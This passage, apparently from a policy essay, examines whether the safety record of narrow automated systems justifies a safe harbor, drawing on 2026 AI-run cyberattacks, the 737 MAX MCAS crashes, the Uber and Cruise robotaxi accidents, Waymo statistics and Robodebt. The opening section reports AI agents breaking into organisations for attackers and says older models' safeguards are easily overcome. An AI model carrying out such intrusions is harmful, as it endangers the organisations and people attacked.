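American agencies describe much the same thing. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports "numerous incidents" at federal, state and local agencies and at critical infrastructure organizations. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, warns of a broader shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order directs the FBI to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term in the title is not a judgment about how capable the systems are.

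The FBI and CISA leave the scale of the harm unclear. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out that the FBI names no victims and counts no incidents, and that CISA doesn't separate attempts from break-ins. In the campaigns on record, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The security company CrowdStrike gave one of the few usable figures, finding that a Chinese group targeted more than 200 organizations in October and planted malware at nine of them, or less than 5%.

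The tool in that campaign was ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own network to find weak points. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse, but this did little to stop copies from spreading. A survey of internet data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about nine in ten of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number isn't a count of attackers.

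### General-purpose models and scarce skill

These attacks are not direct evidence about narrow systems, because the tools mostly run on large language models. ARTEX's abilities come from a general-purpose model, even though it has one purpose and its developer could call it a single-task tool. The whole internet is also hardly the "constrained operational environment" that Tsalidis's bills require. ARTEX probably doesn't meet Aguirre's definition either, because the makers of a language model don't train it only to test networks. The incidents of 2026 therefore don't belong in the record of narrow AI, and the agencies haven't published enough to show whether any of them passed the catastrophe threshold.

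The AI-run attacks are more useful as evidence of why the past was quieter. The NCSC and CISA say the attackers are using familiar methods against familiar weaknesses. Those weaknesses existed before September 2026, some for decades, yet most organizations escaped serious harm. The main change seems to be that attacks now require less work from skilled people. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI's view that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once.

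At a conference in November, Eric Loui of CrowdStrike described an attacker who asked a model to find a way into a specific healthcare organization in Argentina, without explaining how to look for one. After 90 minutes the agent had found a weakness and exploited it. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports Loui as saying that many groups use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If older models are enough, the shortage of skilled attackers must have been protecting many poorly defended organizations.

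Other factors may explain part of the rise. Software makers have disclosed far more flaws this year, which gives attackers more to exploit, and victims and agencies may be quicker to notice and report AI's involvement. Without counts from before and after, nobody can say how much of the increase happened because skill became easier to obtain. Still, the agencies' descriptions all suggest that this contributed, and it would explain why attacks increased without becoming more inventive.

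That skill doesn't require a general-purpose model. A company could train a system only to find and exploit weaknesses in networks, and it would have a better claim to be narrow than ARTEX does. We could learn little about it from the years when such systems were too weak to replace a skilled person. AI's hacking ability is also improving quickly. On December 1 the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A test network is not a real company, but the unreliability that hampered the spies of 2025 clearly offers less protection than it did.

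Defenders are also short of skilled people. Incident response firms, which help organizations after a break-in, told Reuters in late November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig. Some were turning clients away because they lacked staff, although not all firms agreed about the strain (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). In 2017 a researcher could still stop a global outbreak on the evening it began, but in several of the attacks that Microsoft described in October 2026, a group went from first targeting an organization to privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours.

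The FBI now advises organizations to let their systems take the first defensive steps automatically, such as canceling stolen passwords and cutting off affected machines, and to have staff review those steps afterward. This replaces a human safeguard with an automated one when speed matters most. But a false alarm could then shut down a hospital's or a port's computers before anyone has checked it.

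## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Airlines have used automatic flight controls for decades, with trained pilots ready to take over. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, so each exceeds the catastrophe threshold of 100 deaths. MCAS was narrow because it had a single task, and autonomous because it acted without a pilot's approval. Nobody intended any harm, so the crashes also contradict the weaker version of premise 2, which counts only accidental catastrophes and which NotPetya did not contradict.

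### What MCAS was for

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than the previous generation's and sit differently on the wing. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, the engines tend to push the nose up further, toward a stall. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. That saved airlines money because pilots who already flew the 737 needed less new training.

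MCAS countered the upward push by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Boeing's slides, in a hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), give a limit of 2.5 degrees per activation at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took a little over nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but this also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

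Repeating the correction makes sense if the angle is actually still too high. But MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, switching between them from one flight to the next. If the sensor in use stuck at a high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down however often the pilots countered it.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns and extended it to low speeds during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes MCAS changing from a "relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive" one. MCAS could then do more harm, though its range of tasks had barely grown.

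### Three flights with a bad sensor

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight that landed safely. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigation board (NTSB), reconstructs the flight from the preliminary accident reports. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for the whole flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight.

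He reported the instrument warnings after landing, but the logbook entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault, according to the Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019).

On October 29, 2018, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS started again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

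On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew discussed the switches that cut the electric trim and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the aircraft began to dive.

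Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who accepted a computer's mistake, these pilots tried to counteract one. MCAS could repeat its error throughout the flight, and the pilots had to correct it every time while working out the cause amid several false warnings.

MCAS was not the only cause. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and thought the crash would not have happened without the factors other than MCAS. But few air accidents have a single cause, so excluding every accident with several causes would leave almost none in the record.

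### Pilots as the backup

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The NTSB explains that such ratings determine how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognize the problem, counter it at once without exceptional skill, and follow a memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

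Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor failure that triggered MCAS. The test pilots therefore didn't face the shaking control column or the warnings about speed and altitude. On the flights that crashed, one failed sensor caused all of these at once.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly to MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), pilots are expected under FAA guidance to recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In a simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. The committee's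 Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh in tone, but this finding comes from Boeing's own records.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the FAA's agreement, on the grounds that unnecessary information might confuse pilots. In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS and a trained pilot together formed the system, and called MCAS "just a little bit of software". A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots hadn't even known it was there.

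Key FAA certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they didn't know about the revision of MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Aguirre would let a narrow system into his safe harbor once an agency or auditor had approved its safety case. MCAS had gone through a similar approval process, which gave little assurance of safety because the reviewers lacked important facts.

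Boeing used a version of the argument from the record in 2013, when it asked the FAA for an exception from parts of a newer rule on cockpit alerts, including provisions to limit false ones. In its slides, Boeing argued that the existing alerts had served the 737 fleet effectively for more than 45 years, but the aircraft flown in those years did not have MCAS. Boeing also argued, reasonably, that pilots would fly both old and new 737s and might react badly to two kinds of alert. It isn't clear that full compliance with the rule would have prevented either crash.

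### The forecast of 15 more crashes

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing pilots to respond to the failure by switching off the electric trim and leaving it off. In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime, killing about 2,921 people.

The estimate assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. The predicted total is 15 crashes either way, but the average gap between them is roughly two years with the shorter lifetime and three with the longer. The most important assumption was that 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly. According to Polek's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15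 More Max Crashes* (2019), the estimate assumed they would do so within ten seconds.

The FAA requires at least a directive when this method gives a result above 0.02, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The MAX result was 770 times higher. Yet the FAA wrote on its risk form that the danger was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until Boeing changed the software, which the agency expected by July 2019.

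That decision is easier to understand if we convert the 15.4 crashes into a rate. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, that is 144,000 aircraft-years, or one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years or so. Some 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would fly only about 230 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash before the fix was therefore about one in 40. That is still a large risk to accept when a crash could kill nearly 200 people, but it is much smaller than "15 more crashes" suggests.

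The result depends almost entirely on the 99% figure. By December, two crews were known to have faced the failure, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews had failed to handle it, the same method would have predicted 770 crashes over the fleet's lifetime and more than one before July. Two crews are far too few to establish a failure rate, and the FAA could reasonably expect its directive to help. But the test pilot's slow reaction was a reason to doubt the 99% figure, and the FAA apparently didn't know about it.

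The estimate almost certainly understated the danger, since the second crash came three months later. An FAA representative later said that such analyses often overstate the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the inspector general later criticized the FAA's outdated guidance on risk assessment and its lack of measurable data on human performance.

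The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019. Pilots were the human safeguard on each flight, but protecting the whole fleet required regulators, who acted only after 346 people had died. The tests before the aircraft's return are also in dispute. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure.

### Was MCAS the wrong kind of software?

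One could argue that MCAS doesn't belong in a record of narrow AI because it was conventional software. Engineers wrote its rules, and it learned nothing from data.

As with NotPetya, excluding hand-written software also excludes its successes. Most automated flying has relied on such software, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a five-year average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Aviation's record is long and mostly good if conventional automation counts, but it then includes at least two catastrophes. Counting only learned systems would exclude MCAS but leave very little of the record.

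A learned controller could have made the same mistake as the hand-written code if it had relied on the same single sensor and had the same power over the stabilizer. If it had been trained on examples of broken sensors, it might have ignored the reading of 74.5 degrees, because no airliner climbs at that angle of attack. Hand-written code that compared the plane's two sensors would also have caught the error.

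MCAS also complicates the idea that older systems were safe because their abilities were modest. It was among the least capable systems in the record and could not detect an absurd sensor reading, but its failures killed more people than the Patriot's errors because Boeing had connected it to the controls of full airliners.

A safe harbor based on narrow scope would probably treat the original MCAS and a learned replacement alike. Both have a fixed and limited task under Aguirre's definition. Tsalidis's bills exclude the original as conventional software and would probably exclude the replacement as a single-task system. To treat the two differently, a law would need a standard based on how well the maker can show what the system will do when something breaks.

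### Certifying a learned replacement

A learned version of MCAS would probably be harder to certify with present methods. Safety engineers trace each possible failure to its effects, and they could do this for MCAS by reading its rules. Boeing's slides from November 15, 2018, show in a few lines how one bad sensor leads to repeated nose-down movements. A neural network has no comparable list of rules, so its maker would have to rely more on testing. Under Boeing's guidelines, a possible catastrophe is a safety issue if its probability is above about one in a billion, with some exceptions, and no feasible number of test flights can confirm a rate that low.

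Simulation would help, since a maker could run a learned controller through millions of flights with broken sensors and repeat the tests after every change. But a simulator only tests the conditions that someone puts into it, and Boeing's left out the false warnings. It might be more promising to add a simple engineered limit that stops the stabilizer before the pilots lose the ability to hold the nose up. Regulators could then certify that limit without understanding everything inside the controller.

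With either approach, pilots would still need to recognize a failure within seconds. A learned system could be harder for them to predict if it responded differently to situations that looked alike. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends removing hazards through design and relying as little as possible on pilots to contain them. This advice would apply to both kinds of software.

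## Driverless cars and how much safe mileage proves

There is much better safety data on driverless cars than the FAA had on MCAS. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. American rules require the company to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury. Two earlier accidents, at Uber and Cruise, show what kinds of problems a good safety record can hide.

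### A test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk, and the car was traveling at about 45 mph with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the software's decisions to fractions of a second.

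The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. But Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It labeled her a vehicle, an unknown object and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movements, so it treated her either as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

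Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard in such moments, to avoid reacting to false alarms. During that second, the software checked the danger again or the supervisor took over, but the car gave the supervisor no warning. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car would only sound an alert and slow gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

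This design relied on the supervisor, who had already supervised the car on this route 73 times. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, a weakness Hawley also found in Patriot crews.

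Uber had removed two other safeguards. It had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it had the Volvo's own emergency braking switch off in self-driving mode. It did this because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one command over another. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

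Uber could also have used in-car video to check whether its supervisors were paying attention, but it rarely did. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests, so no state official had to ask about any of this.

### The Cruise car that moved again

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran cars in San Francisco without safety drivers aboard. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car hit her at almost 19 mph, ran over her and stopped, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later with her still underneath.

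In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman reconstructs the accident from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it began its usual response of pulling over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 100 feet, but the software stopped it because one wheel began to slip against her legs, without ever recognizing that someone was trapped.

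Cruise intended the pullover as a safety measure, but like the trading firms' pauses in 2010, it made matters worse in a situation its designers hadn't planned for.

Contractors providing remote help from Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but by then the car was already moving. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that the contractors did. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's link to ask the contractors to keep it still.

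Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman, but the engineering report it commissioned found that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. That was only 0.78 seconds before impact, too little time for most people, though fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of driverless cars.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued a suspension order three weeks later. According to the order (California DMV, 2023), Cruise met officials the day after the accident and showed them a video that ended at the car's first stop. The department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's law firm concluded that staff had tried to play the full video and that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. But more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

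Cruise also left it out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The company later admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) reports.

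The day after the accident, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road. The chief executive refused and, according to Koopman, called the accident an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. This was a smaller version of the argument that the absence of catastrophes so far supports a safe harbor for narrow AI.

The company's later analysis undermined that argument. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) found the same fault in all 950 of its driverless systems, in software dating from October 2021. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The cars had previously driven more than 5 million miles without injuring a pedestrian, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report.

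### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has driven more than fifty times as far as Cruise had then. The figures below cover all its driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They include every crash of each kind, regardless of fault. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals come from applying Waymo's statistical method to those counts.

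| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the benchmark for injuries to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%.

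The results depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is about the same in San Francisco (0.67) as in Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Los Angeles has the smallest reduction in injury crashes, at 65%.

The average human may also be too easy a comparison, since the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that nobody has good figures for how far sober drivers travel, but it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving newer cars.

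The comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car, so it leaves out crashes in which a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else. This exclusion makes sense because police data leave out untouched vehicles too, but it means the figures provide little evidence about robotaxis that obstruct traffic or emergency crews.

Waymo also has an interest in the result, although it publishes the data that others need to repeat the analysis, and its methods have passed peer review. The gap is too large for these objections to explain. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers, at the benchmark rate, would have had about 58. Even if the true human figure were only a third of that, it would be about 19. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the conditions where Waymo operates.

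Waymo counts fatal crashes among its serious crashes but gives no separate rate for them, because it has not driven enough miles to test one.

### How many miles a clean record needs

How far would a car have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than a person? Suppose that deaths happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in T miles is then e^(−λT). A high rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so we can look for the rate at which the chance of such a record falls to 5%:

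e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

The zero-event bound is the highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no events. After a million miles without a death, the bound is three deaths per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but a million miles without a death can't rule out a rate just below three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They set 3/T equal to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a T of about 275 million miles, all without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating a rate this low to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

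By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than 271 million miles, and at millions of miles a week it must have passed 275 million soon afterward. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo wasn't to blame, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which the other driver was at fault. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

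At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would still have one death or none about a fifth of the time, so a low count doesn't yet prove that Waymo's cars are less deadly. That rate is also a national one that includes freeways and country roads, and a rate for city streets would be a fairer test. Waymo's much lower rate of serious injuries is a good, though indirect, reason to expect fewer deaths too.

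The same formula shows how little the earlier records could prove. Uber's fleet had traveled the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles, before the fatal crash. Even with no deaths over that distance, the formula could only rule out rates above one death per 187,000 miles, roughly 490 times the human rate.

Cruise's 5 million miles were not much better evidence of safety. If its fault caused a dangerous collision once every 10 million miles on average, there was a 61% chance of seeing none in 5 million miles. If it caused one every 100 million miles, the chance was 95%. So at either rate, the chief executive's good record was the most likely outcome even with the fault in every car.

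The bound also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo combines miles from all its software and hardware versions because, it says, separating them would leave too few miles for each comparison. That's reasonable for measuring what the cars have done so far. But a new version can remove old faults and introduce others, so miles driven by an earlier version are weaker evidence about the next one.

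### Faults that reach every car at once

Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent. One driver running a red light in Phoenix doesn't make another more likely to run one in Atlanta. But cars that share software can all fail for the same reason on the same day, which violates the formula's assumption that events are independent.

San Francisco had a mild example on December 20, 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

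The cars were programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But when a car had low confidence in a decision, it sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm it, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. The waiting cars added to the congestion. A post at Stanford CIS, a law school research center, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult for an operator that treats each car as independent.

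Waymo had its cars pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). It also announced a fleet-wide software update to help the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively".

Cruise's car had made the opposite mistake in 2023 by moving before a person could look. Koopman thinks public anger over stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars that way. Waiting for help is usually safer for a single car, but it works only if someone is free to answer. When hundreds of cars wait together, they can block an ambulance. An update that makes cars ask for help less often reduces the remote staff's workload but also removes some human checks.

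A day like this barely changes the crash rate. The 271 million miles include an enormous number of left turns but very few citywide blackouts. For a fault that affects the whole fleet, the relevant exposure is the number of blackouts or software updates, not miles. If a company had sent out 50 updates without a dangerous fault, the zero-event bound would be 3/50, or about 6% per update, no matter how far the cars had driven.

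Suppose a bad update went to 3,000 cars, and one in thirty of them killed a person before the company could stop them. A hundred people would die, which meets the catastrophe threshold, even if the fleet's average safety record had looked excellent the day before.

Koopman wants regulators to treat the blackout as a warning about larger emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove its cars can handle an earthquake. A record of ordinary driving, however long, would not prove this.

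Faults can also be present in every car without showing up in the injury figures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The NTSB has investigated a separate collision near a school in Santa Monica. The car slowed from about 17 mph to 6 mph before it struck a child, who reported minor injuries, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Crash statistics count that collision as one minor injury, but they leave out cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

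### The conditions behind the record

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. None of its five cities gets much snow. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little. These limits narrow the driving task and make the record more informative, because the next million miles will be much like the last million. The record is a weaker guide to driving on icy roads or at 70 mph.

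Other safeguards are outside the driving software. Remote staff respond when a car requests help in a confusing situation, and Waymo credits them with helping it expand safely. Before releasing new software, Waymo tests it against safety criteria and prepares a safety case. Cruise introduced its 2023 software repair gradually, installing it first in test cars with human supervisors. This limits the damage if the repair is itself faulty.

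California also uses permits as a check, with separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering rides to the public. This separation is useful because the state can suspend some permits and leave others in place. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) shows that the department suspended Cruise's two driverless permits but still let the company test with safety drivers.

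Aguirre's safe harbor would leave existing car regulation in place. Waymo's cars have had that kind of oversight in California, and the company has kept several safeguards of its own. Its record is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if a developer dropped such safeguards, as Uber did when it stopped putting a second employee in the car and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking.

An ordinary crash harms only a few people, which has kept driverless cars well below the catastrophe threshold so far. But the threshold applies to the total deaths a developer's cars cause over twelve months, and fleets are growing. At the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company's cars would cause 100 deaths a year if they drove 9.2 billion miles a year, about 0.3% of all American driving. A fleet five times safer would reach the same total with about 1.4% of American driving,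 even though human drivers would have killed about 500 people over that distance.

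## Robodebt and harms spread over many people

A large fleet of driverless cars could pass the catastrophe threshold through many separate crashes. Automated government decisions also harm people one at a time, mostly by taking their money. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people to repay welfare benefits. Robodebt was narrow because it only compared income records and calculated debts. It was largely autonomous because it could raise a debt without an official checking the case. No single debt was a catastrophe, so whether the scheme counts as one depends on how one adds up the debts.

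### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records cover longer periods, often a whole year. To estimate fortnightly income, Robodebt divided the income on the tax record evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported, as Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment approving a settlement with the victims.

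Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. These are round numbers, not the real Australian rates. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job and claims the full $500 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. She reports all of this correctly, so she owes nothing.

Her employer reports paying her $26,000 that year. The system divides this by 26 and counts $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. On that income her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50. The system calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the false debt to $6,435.

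Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing. According to Austaxpolicy, more than 90% of recipients with variable income had periods when they earned over A$100 a fortnight more or less than their average.

### What the officers had done

The government had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Robodebt changed how it followed up on those comparisons, according to the overview of the later Royal Commission, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details.

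Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work themselves by explaining the discrepancy online. If they didn't, the system generally used the average. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could expect most debts to be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had averaged debts. Some recipients had moved and never received the letter. Others no longer had their payslips, because the checks went back about five years and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff had also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

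Without the officers, staff time no longer limited the number of cases. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) cites a Senate committee's finding that "debt interventions" rose from 20,000 in one financial year to nearly 800,000 in the next. The added cases were also less likely to involve real debts, because officers had already reviewed the most suspicious ones. As with the Patriot batteries in 2003, fewer real targets meant that a larger share of the results would be wrong.

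### Money, law and deaths

According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In Shorten's *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister gives a higher figure of 526,000 people. The government agreed in 2020 to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). In September the payments were still due "before the end of 2026" (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

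The scheme also failed to save money. The government had expected its wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Royal Commission estimated that Robodebt saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up.

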